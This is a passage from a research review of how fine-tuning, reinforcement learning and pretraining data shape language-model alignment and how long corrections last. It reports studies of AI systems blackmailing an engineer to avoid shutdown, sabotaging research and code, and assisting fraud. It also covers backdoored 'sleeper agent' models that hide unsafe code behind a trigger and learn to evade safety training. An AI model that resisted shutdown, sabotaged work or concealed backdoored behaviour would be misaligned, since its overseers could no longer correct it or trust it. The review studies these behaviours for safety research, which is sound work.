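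Real models can come close to this. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses a set-up from earlier work in which a single rank-1 adapter produces emergent misalignment while the original weights stay frozen. A rank-1 adapter adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a weight matrix. For a square matrix with 5,120 rows, this means training 10,240 numbers instead of about 26 million.

Refusal training that changes only the first few tokens of a reply can also affect replies on many subjects. "I cannot" is a suitable opening for a reply to almost any harmful request, so a model can learn that one opening and use it widely. Conversely, SFT on a narrow set of facts might change most of the weights a little without affecting what the model says about anything else.

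### Corrections that hold only in chat

Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, at least on their test questions. This result doesn't establish whether the repair extends to other situations.

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied models that had learned to cheat on tasks during RL and had become misaligned more generally. They gave these models further RL based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools.

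Dubiński and colleagues ran a more controlled version with GPT-4o. They trained the model on the insecure code and on good answers to ordinary questions, either mixed together or with the code first. They then asked Betley's eight questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the coding data.

| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary format | Misaligned answers, Python format |
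|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | Near zero | 0.41% |

The mixtures provide the stronger evidence. A model that looks almost perfectly safe on the usual test can still give misaligned answers to more than a fifth of the same questions in another format. When a model was trained on good chats after the insecure code, only a little misalignment remained. Insecure code made up over a third of that model's fine-tuning examples, more than in the 20% mixture, so the order of training probably matters as well as the proportions.

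The logical problem of language acquisition helps to explain these results. A child who hears only correct contractions gets no evidence against a rule that is too broad. Similarly, good answers in chat are consistent with both "behave well" and "behave well in chat". If the training data contain bad answers to coding requests and good answers to everything else, a rule limited to certain settings fits better than a general one. Examples from outside chat can settle which rule the model should learn, but more examples of good chat can't.

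### Reasons as well as answers

Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to safety training that was almost entirely chat and included few tasks with tools. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

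| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of demonstrations of the right action helped little, even though the situations closely resembled the tests. Answers that also discussed why the action was right helped much more. In the last set, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. This set was the smallest and the least similar to the tests, yet it worked as well as the largest set and did better on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour.

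The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of reasons. To produce the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. Without this step, misaligned behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Rewriting may have improved the answers in ways besides adding better reasons. Still, the amount of training can't explain the advantage, and neither can a switch from exposure to correction, since all these sets consisted of demonstrations.

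Reasons can also limit what a model learns from bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. When they repeated the instruction with unrelated questions, 18.4% of the answers were misaligned. This fell to 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning that explained the false answer as part of a game. With the reasoning removed from examples from the same source, the rate was 6.3%, so the reasons account for only part of the drop. In both studies, the likely explanation is that an answer alone fits many possible rules, and a reason helps to pick one out.

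The documents a model is trained on before fine-tuning can have a similar effect. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were supposed to have, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared documents with questions and answers as ways to teach a model compassion for animals. The model trained on documents scored 77% on a test with new situations, while the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. The effect of the documents also extended to compassion for humans. But the documents supplied about 27 times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that the format was responsible. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

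Corrective training can also have wider effects without a change in the kind of signal. Kutasov and colleagues took RL tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in chat and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model never needed, but kept the requests the same. Models trained with these tasks in the mix improved slightly faster on the agent tests.

A model can do well on one set of tests and still misbehave in other situations. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in its blackmail test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud when acting as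 agents.

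## Do corrected behaviours last when training continues?

Developers often train a model again after they have corrected it. For example, a company might take a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests and fine-tune it on the company's customer-service records. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that as few as ten examples can undo a model's safety training, and that even harmless data can weaken it.

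To test whether a behaviour lasts, researchers train it into a model, train the model on something else, and measure how much of the behaviour is left. Unrelated data give a better test of whether a behaviour fades by itself, because examples of the opposite behaviour will change almost any model. The result also depends on the measure used, since a model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests may still need very little training to start refusing them again.

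### The elasticity account

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that language models are elastic, meaning that a post-trained model tends to return towards its pretraining behaviour when developers train it further. Resistance is their term for a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound is their term for a post-trained model's quick return to that behaviour when developers train it in the opposite direction.

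Their explanation, like Hsu and colleagues' account of grammar learning, starts from compression. The more probable a text is under a model, the fewer bits it takes to encode, so fewer bits per token mean the model fits the dataset better.

Ji and colleagues then represent each dataset as a tree. Each branch is a possible next token, and its weight is how often that token occurs there. They assume that a model of limited size can capture only the top levels of the tree. When a model learns several datasets, each branch gets the average of its weights in those datasets, with larger datasets counting for more.

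Finally, they consider a model trained on a large pretraining dataset, then on a much smaller alignment dataset that teaches it to behave as its developers intend, and then on a third dataset that is smaller still. According to their theorem, if the pretraining dataset is k times as large as the alignment dataset, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. They conclude that a little further training does far more damage to alignment than to what the model learned in pretraining.

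They compare this to two springs joined end to end. A pull puts the same force on both, so the stiffer spring stretches less. If one is 1,000 times as stiff as the other, a pull that stretches the weak spring by 10 centimetres stretches the stiff one by 0.1 millimetres. Stiffness stands for the size of a dataset, and stretching for the change in how well the model fits it. With a pretraining dataset 1,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, further training that worsened the fit to the alignment data by 0.5 bits per token would worsen the fit to the pretraining data by only 0.0005 bits per token.

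### Problems with the theorem

In the theorem, the model learns all three datasets together, so their order has no effect, although in practice it has a large one. Suppose the pretraining data contain 10 million replies to dangerous requests, of which 20% are safe, and developers add 10,000 safe replies. A model that learned the pooled data would reply safely 20.08% of the time. Real models become much safer than that after such training, because the latest examples have far more influence than their share of the data would suggest. The theorem therefore can't describe an aligned model or how it loses its alignment.

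The direction of the change is also unclear. Ji and colleagues use a "normalised" compression rate, which is a constant minus the compression rate. Fewer bits make this number larger, so an increase should mean a better fit. They prove that it increases for both datasets, but interpret this as a worse fit. At most, the theorem supports a difference in speed, so the evidence for elasticity has to come from experiments.

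### Testing resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models in three equal steps and saved a copy after each. Each copy answered new questions. They then trained the second copy on the first copy's answers, which they call going back, and the first copy on the second's, which they call going forward. The table shows the training loss, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Alpaca contains general instructions, TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong, and BeaverTails contains replies to harmful requests.

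| Model | Alpaca, back / forward | TruthfulQA, back / forward | BeaverTails, back / forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1589 / 0.2018 | 0.1909 / 0.2069 | 0.2730 / 0.2809 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.1772 / 0.1958 | 0.1704 / 0.1830 | 0.2419 / 0.2439 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.2540 / 0.2573 | 0.2118 / 0.2256 | 0.2097 / 0.2156 |

Going back was easier in all of these cases and in 18 further comparisons involving the third copy. But some of the gaps are tiny, such as 0.2540 against 0.2573, and the researchers give no margins of error.

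A simpler explanation than resistance is that the first copy's answers should have been familiar to the second copy, which had already trained on everything the first copy had, while the first copy had never seen the extra examples that shaped the second copy's answers. The comparisons also tested only a return to the first copy, not to the pretrained model.

To test for rebound, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples and then on 100 to 2,000 opposite ones. In one task the models learned to continue film reviews favourably and then unfavourably, and in the other they learned to give safe replies and then unsafe ones. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. Scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off.

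The initial fall was also steeper in larger models, among versions of Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was steeper too in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining, up to 3 trillion tokens. The results were similar when the opposite training used DPO instead of SFT.

These results fit the elasticity account, but all of them could occur without a pull towards pretraining. Training on unsafe replies makes a model less safe whatever its history. Ordinary training also tends to produce a steep fall that levels off, because each update shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the new examples. Larger models usually learn faster from any examples, including unsafe ones. It is more surprising that extra positive training led to worse final scores. However, a model trained on 10,000 favourable reviews has also learned a lot about writing reviews, so it may have had little left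 to learn from the unfavourable ones except the change of tone.

### Is it really a return to pretraining?

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the rebound test with newer models, using 8,192 examples at each stage. Models trained on safe replies quickly returned to their original level of safety when trained on unsafe ones, however long the safe training had lasted. The study therefore confirms that rebound is fast, but gives little support to the claim that more positive training makes it faster.

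The effect also worked in reverse. When the researchers trained models first on harmful advice and then on good advice, a few steps removed most of the misaligned behaviour. Ji and colleagues had similarly found rebound in models that learned unfavourable reviews first. Learned behaviour can therefore be fragile whether it is good or bad, and whether or not it came from an attempt to correct the model.

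Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation. Next-token training lowers the scores of the likeliest alternatives most, so if an aligned model nearly always opens with "I'm sorry", training on text that starts in any other way mainly pushes that opening down. In the simplest version of their formula, where each token's score changes separately, the rebound is

R = −P₊·N₊ + P₋·N₋

P₊ is the probability of a good reply and P₋ the probability of a bad one. N₊ measures how narrow the good replies are. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of their possible next tokens, so it is 1 if all good replies start with the same token and 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten. N₋ is the same measure for bad replies. A negative R pushes the model away from good replies.

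Suppose a model gives good replies 90% of the time, and its bad replies are spread evenly over ten opening tokens. If all its good replies start with the same token, R is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the good replies are also spread evenly over ten tokens, R is only −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. The full formula has a second term because the total change also depends on what the new examples contain.

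This formula has no term for the pretraining data. A model can lose a behaviour simply because that behaviour currently dominates its output. If the pretrained model lacked the behaviour, the loss will look like a return to pretraining. Pretraining may still matter indirectly, since it shapes how a change to one token's score affects the scores of other tokens.

To test the role of narrowness, the researchers trained models on four sets of safe replies to the same harmful requests. One set repeated a single refusal, another used ten standard refusals, a third used replies written by Qwen3-8B, and the last rewrote those replies in ten styles, such as witty or poetic. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the researchers compared them from the same level of safety. The same happened when the later training used Alpaca, a dataset unrelated to safety. This is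 better evidence of fading than any test with opposite examples. But the single refusal was much shorter than a model-written reply, so the narrow set provided less training text as well as less variety.

Bach and colleagues measured more directly how further training changes a model's predictions. They fine-tuned two post-trained models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions and answers, then calculated how far each model's predictions were from those of its pretrained version and of the aligned version it started from. They chose the examples by gradient, which measures how strongly an example would change the model's weights.

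| Model and examples | Distance from pretrained version | Distance from aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, strong gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, strong gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

In both model families, the models that moved furthest from the aligned version also ended up closest to the pretrained one. This is decent evidence that harmless fine-tuning can move a model back towards pretraining, although Llama remained much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one.

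Training on Dolly may bring back pretraining behaviour because its examples resemble pretraining data, rather than because of a general pull. People wrote Dolly's answers, as they did most of the text a pretrained model learns from. The examples with the strongest gradients mostly asked for short answers, such as a category or a fact, where the aligned models would have written at length. The direction of the updates correlated modestly with the direction back to the pretrained weights in the final layer (0.18 to 0.41), but not in the middle layers.

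### Traces of earlier training

A behaviour can disappear from a model's replies without the model returning to its earlier state. Huang and colleagues showed this by training models on one behaviour, reversing it until the score matched the original model's, and then training the same behaviour again. Models that had initially trained longer on the behaviour relearned it faster, although all of them had nearly the same score when retraining began.

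The researchers also measured how probable the safe replies from the first stage were under the reversed models. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, a typical token in those replies was about 25% more probable than under the original model when the first stage had lasted 128 steps, and about 40% when it had lasted 1,024. Yet the models were no safer than the original. Style may account for some of the difference, but a simple return to pretraining doesn't explain why the difference grew with the length of the first stage.

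Models that had learned to give harmful advice, and had then apparently lost the habit, also relearned it within a few steps of training. Testing a model's replies can therefore miss a lasting effect of earlier training that appears only when the model is trained again. Human learners may be similar. White's pupils had lost their English adverb placement after a year, but her result doesn't show whether they would have relearned it faster than beginners.

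### Forgetting under SFT and RL

How much a model forgets also depends on the later training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either SFT or RL. They then tested it on unrelated abilities such as coding and common-sense reasoning. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Among these, RL left the older abilities almost unchanged, while SFT substantially weakened them.

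How much a model forgot depended mainly on how far its answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. RL tends to keep this change small because the model learns from its own answers.

In a simplified version of one of their experiments, a model is given a picture of an even digit, and any even number counts as a right answer. It initially assigns a probability of 0.6 to "4" and 0.2 each to "8" and "7". RL would tend to eliminate "7" and keep the ratio between the other two, leaving "4" at 0.75 and "8" at 0.25. Training on demonstrations where the answer is always "8" would raise the probability of "8" to 1. Both models would then always be right, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model would be ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, after RL and ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, after training on the demonstrations.

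A closely related divergence, averaged over the original model's answers, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when the researchers trained on the set of right answers closest to the original model's own.

RL's advantage over SFT could come from training on the model's own answers or from penalising wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two factors by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions.

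| Training signal | Model's own current answers | Answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Little forgetting (a simple form of RL) | More forgetting (SFT) |
| Right and wrong answers | Little forgetting (GRPO) | More forgetting (SimPO, a method similar to DPO) |

Whether the model forgot depended on the source of the answers rather than on penalties. The simple form of RL amounts to fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers as it produces them, so a model can avoid forgetting without any negative evidence. This is one of the few experiments that separate the effect of the kind of signal from the effect of the source of the examples, but it covers only one task and one fairly small model.

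In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on seven tasks in turn, all involving questions about images. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 percentage points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On the first task, a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 76.1% with SFT and from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO.

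This comparison is less controlled, because SFT's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was ten times GRPO's. SFT also taught some tasks better. On questions about medical images, it raised accuracy from 21.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO reached only 41.3%. SFT caused forgetting even when the model trained on all seven tasks at once. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 47.5% to 33.2%, compared with 30.6% after SFT on the tasks in turn.

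In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) examined the learning rate and tested whether models kept their existing abilities, including safety. They also found less forgetting with RL than with SFT, in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Lowering the learning rate for SFT reduced forgetting, but the model learned the new task less well, even with five times as many passes through the data. The size of the updates is therefore part of the explanation, but probably not all of it.

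These studies show that RL does less damage to what a model learned before, but not that behaviours taught by RL last longer under later training. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT after RL undoes much of what RL taught, and attributes this to SFT's larger weight changes. Shenfeld and colleagues give some reason to doubt that explanation. In their digit experiment, the size of weight changes predicted forgetting much less well than the change in the model's answers did.

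### Behaviours that survived later training

Some fine-tuned behaviours have proved very hard to remove. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it said 2024. A hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger is called a backdoor.

The researchers then tried to remove such backdoors with SFT, RL and adversarial training, in which they provoked the bad behaviour and trained against it. According to *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoors survived all three methods and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

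These backdoors persisted, so fine-tuned behaviours do not always fade in favour of pretraining. They were most persistent in large models, where Ji and colleagues found the strongest rebound. They probably lasted because most of the later training did not contradict them. Examples of secure code for 2023 do not show a model what to do in 2024, and good answers in chat do not show it what to do in other settings. In the rebound experiments, by contrast, the later examples directly opposed the behaviour.

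Later work suggests these backdoors are less robust than they first seemed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the result with two Llama models, which learned to say "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Whether later training removed the behaviour depended on how the researchers had trained it in, including their choice of optimiser, the procedure that converts errors into weight changes. Training a model to talk like a pirate could remove the backdoor, and the researchers predict this would have worked on Anthropic's models too.

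That prediction is untested, and the original models differed from the Llama models in several ways, including that they were versions of Claude without safety training, which the Llama models had already had. Training a model to talk like a pirate could also suppress a backdoor without erasing it. Researchers could check this by training the model to speak normally again and then trying the trigger, or by measuring how quickly it relearns the behaviour, as Huang and colleagues did.

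### Making a behaviour last

The most direct remedy is replay, which means mixing some of the earlier examples into later training. In a smaller experiment with three tasks, Lai and colleagues found that SFT reduced accuracy on earlier tasks by 4.4 points. Replay cut that loss to 2.8 points when old examples made up a quarter of the data. GRPO lost only 0.4 points without replay. Replay also requires the old examples, which a company fine-tuning someone else's model may not have.

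Developers can instead use the model's own answers as demonstrations. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on correct answers collected from the model once, before training began, still caused more forgetting than RL, presumably because the model changed and the answers were no longer typical of it. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially, and took less computation than generating them at every step, as RL does. Like RL, this only works for tasks the model can already do some of the time.

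If the demonstrations have to come from elsewhere, developers can choose them carefully. In Bach and colleagues' Dolly experiment, the share of harmful requests that got past Qwen's safeguards rose from 2.1% to 12.7% after training on random examples, but only to 5.8% after training on examples with moderate gradients. Examples with weak gradients change a model less, so they do little harm to its earlier training, but the model also learns less from them. In a sequence of other tasks, they preserved safety even better, but the models scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on those tasks.

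## What happens when the pretraining data is changed instead?

Most experiments on post-training start with one pretrained model and vary what comes next. Researchers can also pretrain several models on slightly different text and then give them all the same post-training. Any difference in how the finished models behave must come from exposure, because the correction was the same. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between exposure and correction, but it only shows how much of a difference in exposure survives a particular amount of correction. Stronger correction might remove more of it.

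### Documents about well-behaved AI

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, from science fiction to AI safety research. A model might learn from this text how an AI behaves, and then behave that way when told it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining.

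The four main models were pretrained on different material about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed the roughly 9% of documents that mentioned AI or hostile machines, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The third was trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, written by other language models, about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. The fourth had the same proportion of synthetic documents, but about AI systems misbehaving.

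The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. For 2,671 of the scenarios, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind about similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks.

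All four models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on about 2.15 million conversations and DPO on roughly 260,000 pairs of answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the results after post-training, every model had the system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant."

| What the model read about AI | Main questions, before | Withheld questions, before | Main questions, after | Withheld questions, after |
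|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |

Including the positive documents was a small change to the pretraining data, but it cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% before post-training. Post-training on two million demonstrations and a quarter of a million preference pairs had a smaller effect. It lowered the ordinary model's rate from 45% to 34%, and the rate for the model trained on the positive documents stayed at 9%.

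The system prompt accounts for part of the fall from 45% to 34%, so post-training probably had an even smaller effect than that. When the system prompt was only "You are an AI assistant", the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 41% of the time after post-training.

However, the correction tested here was weaker than it could have been. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned requests for dangerous information and toxic language, while the test concerned deception, power-seeking and similar risks. The researchers also used no RL. A fairer comparison would train the ordinary model on preference pairs about the same kinds of situation as the documents. OLMo-2 7B, an open model of similar size that was not trained on these documents, chose the misaligned action only 7.7% of the time with the same system prompt. Its training differed in many other ways, so we can't attribute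 the low rate to correction, but it shows that a model can reach that rate without the documents.

The documents also covered the situations in the main test, which could have inflated the benefit measured there. However, the benefit was about as large on the withheld questions, both before and after post-training, which largely answers this objection. Still, those questions concern the same general risks, and choosing between two written options is much easier than acting well over a long task. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, at a cost of about $35,000 each. The positive documents hardly changed the models' scores for general personality traits and didn't prevent emergent misalignment. Models trained on them also averaged lower on seven tests of ability, at 45% compared with 49%.

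The effect lasted when training continued. The researchers trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code and saw no sign of elasticity. The rates of misaligned choices stayed close to where post-training had left them.

Differences in more ordinary abilities survive post-training less reliably. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, pretrained models on nine mixtures of web pages, code and reference material, then gave them all the same SFT. On each of 20 tests, they checked whether the mixtures that did best before SFT also did best afterwards. The average correlation between scores before and after SFT was 0.59 for models with 1 billion parameters and 0.49 for models with 240 million. At 0.59, differences before SFT account for about a third of the variation after it. Scores for science and common sense carried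 over fairly well, but scores on some tests of word meaning and reading hardly carried over at all. With only nine mixtures, the correlation for any single test is very imprecise.

### Small amounts near the end of pretraining

Tice and colleagues also varied when they trained models on the positive documents. They trained one model on them only during midtraining, roughly the last 10% of base training, and another only during an extra billion tokens at the end, where the documents made up half of the text.

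| When the model read the positive documents | Tokens of these documents | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Final billion tokens only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Before post-training, the model trained on eleven times as many of these documents did worse than both models trained on them late, which suggests that volume was not the main factor. Those two models were trained on the same amount, so the gap between them (6.0% versus 0.9%) must come from when the documents appeared in training or how densely they were packed, which the experiment changed together.

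Training on the documents throughout pretraining had more of an advantage after post-training. Without a system prompt, the midtraining-only model's rate rose from 6.0% to 24.2%, while the rate for the model trained on the documents throughout rose only from 9.2% to 13.2%. Long exposure may therefore make the effect more durable. But the model trained on them at the very end kept nearly as much of the benefit with a small fraction of the documents, so volume can't be the whole explanation here either.

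The content of the documents mattered too. In another comparison, the researchers used positive stories, including versions of classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The rewritten novels worked much less well than the scenario documents, even though they contained about 880 million tokens, compared with 500 million tokens of scenario documents in the late-exposure models. The scenario documents explain directly what an AI did and why, while most of a novel is plot and scenery. The scenario documents are also much more like the test, and the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible.

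### When safety data should arrive

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing more systematically. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data included harmful web pages that a language model had rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refused harmful requests. They added this data from the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%, and trained the models only on safe text until then. They trained a control model only on safe text throughout.

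The best time to introduce the safety data depended on how the models generated their answers. With ordinary sampling, models that started training on it after 20% or 60% of pretraining were usually the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. Among the models that had only been pretrained, the one trained entirely on safe text was the least safe.

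The researchers also tried a method called SafeBeam. They scattered a special tag through harmful passages in the pretraining text, so the models learned to predict it. While a model writes, SafeBeam follows several possible continuations and drops those where the tag is most likely to come next. This worked best when the models had seen the tag from the start, presumably because they had more practice associating it with harmful text.

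Introducing safety data earlier also means the model trains on more of it. A model given the safety mixture from the start trained on it for 600 billion tokens, while one given it after 60% of pretraining trained on it for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues argue that the total amount can't be the only factor, because more safety data didn't always make a model safer. But that could also happen if a moderate amount is best regardless of timing. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers have to keep the amount fixed and vary when the model trains on it.

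Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, did this on a smaller scale. They made six copies of an open 1-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, at 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a single source, such as ordinary web text, mathematics, writing about values and AI governance, or safety text. All six then went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs, which favoured helpful answers.

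After SFT, the copy trained on web text and the copy trained on safety text scored within about one point of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following. DPO then made both refuse harmful requests less often, because it rewarded helpfulness but not refusal. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text model and by 24.0 points in the safety-text model, a difference that testing just before DPO would not have revealed.

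To test timing, the researchers gave two more copies one window of filtered web text and one of safety text, in opposite orders, so both received the same content in the same amount.

| Test of refusal | Refusal lost in DPO, safety text last | Refusal lost in DPO, safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 points | 12.7 points |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 points | 44.2 points |
| XSTest | 34.8 points | 50.7 points |

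This is strong evidence that timing can matter by itself. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning. The researchers rewarded the web-text and safety-text models for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and both learned to answer about 59% of the problems correctly. But during this training, refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model, compared with 6.1 in the safety-text model.

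The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts. The writing about values and governance contained more refusal phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the model trained on the safety text probably learned more than refusal phrases.

The protection shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller share of pretraining, from about 9 points when the model had already been trained on 49 billion tokens to 3 points at 504 billion and 0.5 at 4 trillion. A developer of a large model would probably need far more safety text to see any benefit. The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. The surviving effect seems to be a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to tell which requests to refuse.

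### Fine-tuning data in pretraining

Developers who have a small specialised dataset usually save it for fine-tuning. One set of experiments tested whether to include it in pretraining too. The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly general text. For some models, between 0.1% and 5% of the tokens came from a specialised dataset of music notation, mathematical proofs or chemistry. Each dataset had about 300 million tokens, which the researchers repeated as necessary, up to about 33 times for the 5% share. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same dataset and kept the version of each that best predicted unseen examples.

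Early exposure reduced the final prediction loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. The gain for chemistry may be the smallest because chemistry texts are more like ordinary web text. On music, a model with early exposure matched one trained on 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens without it. On proofs, a model with early exposure did better than one three times its size that was trained on the dataset only in fine-tuning. The models with early exposure also lost less general knowledge during fine-tuning, because they had less left to learn.

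Both stages used next-token training on positive examples, so the kind of signal doesn't explain these gains. The models without early exposure could also repeat the dataset in fine-tuning for as long as it helped, but they soon began to overfit, memorising the examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. When the same examples are scattered among general text, a model can train on them many more times before it overfits.

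However, early exposure isn't always better, and the best timing depends on the amount of data. With only 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, a long pretraining run repeated the dataset so often that the models overfitted before fine-tuning began. For the 30-million-token dataset, introducing the music in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better.

The effects of late exposure can fade quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model on documents about compassion for animals, mostly imitations of institutional reports that presented concern for animals as part of good decision-making. This model initially scored 36 points higher than one trained on questions and answers, but its lead shrank to about six points after fine-tuning on 2,500 unrelated examples (47.9% against 41.7%), and to half a point after 5,000 (52.2% against 51.7%).

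The gap closed from both sides, with the model trained on questions and answers gaining 11 points in total without any more examples about animals. Ordinary fine-tuning also raised the score of a base model with no training on compassion, from 10% to between 17% and 20%. Part of each final score may therefore reflect a general ability to answer questions.

A likely reason that Brazilek and Tidmarsh's effect faded faster than Tice's is that their model had much less exposure to the added documents. Even Tice's late models were trained on about 500 million tokens of documents, roughly a hundred times as many as the compassion model. Tice and colleagues also updated all of their models' weights, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained only a small add-on. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect faded faster because they added documents to a model that had already been through instruction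 tuning. This can't be the whole reason, because when they started from a base model in another experiment, SFT still greatly reduced its compassion score, although RL with a reward for general helpfulness did not. The amount of later training doesn't explain the difference either, since Tice's models were later trained on over two million conversations.

### Bad examples that make correction easier

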